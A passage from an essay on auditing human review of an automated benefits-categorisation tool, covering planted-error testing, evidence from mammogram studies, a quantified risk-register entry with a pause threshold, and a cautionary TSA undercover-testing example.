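Planted errors are harder to notice when they are spread over a year than when they all appear in one week. The service with 20,000 cases a year handles about 385 a week, of which about 19 contain a real error. Planting all 50 errors in one week would raise the share of wrong cases that week from 5% to about 16%, and officials would probably notice. Spreading them over a year would raise it only to 5.2%. Any extra care that year-round testing prompts would also protect real claimants all year. If officials are more careful only during a single test week, the result will overstate how well they catch errors in the other 51.

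Some departments might want to plant errors mainly to keep officials alert, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested the idea with simulated mammograms. They replaced the second reader with many extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without one hardly changed. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their task was so clear that people almost never raised one. A benefits department would be closer to the mammogram case, since payments can be ambiguous, so it should check whether false overrides rise along with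 the catch rate.

### A register entry with numbers

Many risk registers would describe this problem in one line, such as "Staff may over-rely on the tool. Mitigation: training." The results from the invented service allow a much more useful entry, which assumes that a wrong award costs a claimant £900 on average before anyone corrects it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An official approves a wrong income category and the department pays the wrong award |
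| Period and volume | One year, 20,000 cases, of which the tool gets about 1,000 wrong |
| Measured catch rate | 80% (40 of 50 planted errors, 95% interval 67% to 89%) |
| Expected uncaught errors | About 200 a year, plausibly 110 to 330 |
| Harm per error | £900, or about £180,000 a year in total (£100,000 to £300,000) |
| Not included | Correct categories that officials wrongly change, which need a separate estimate |
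| Control | Review of every case, with a limit on daily caseload, and training |
| Owner | Head of operations, who sets caseloads and can pause the tool |
| Next test | Fifty new planted errors, spread over the coming year |
| Threshold for pausing | Estimated uncaught errors above 300 a year |

The entry now gives a manager something specific to dispute, which the original line did not. She might think that £900 is too low, or that 200 wrong awards are too many for a tool that saves a few minutes per case. She can also see how much each remedy would have to achieve. Halving the uncaught errors would require a catch rate of 90%, or a tool error rate of 2.5% if the catch rate didn't fall as errors became rarer.

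Under the threshold, at the tool's current error rate, the department pauses the tool if officials catch fewer than 35 of 50 planted errors. With a true catch rate of 80%, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the true rate had fallen to 60%, the department would pause the tool about 90% of the time. The department would also have to pause the tool if its error rate rose to 8%, because officials with the same catch rate would then let through about 320 errors.

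During a pause, officials would categorise payments themselves until the department fixed the cause. This is slow and unpopular, so the department should agree on the threshold for pausing before it sees a bad result.

American airport security shows what can happen without such a rule. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses they had found in undercover tests to a process for fixing them. GAO found that the process had formally resolved none of them, and that officials sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security more recently restricted a key finding from undercover tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Almost five months after the Inspector General issued the final report in November 2025, the agency had not formally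 responded.
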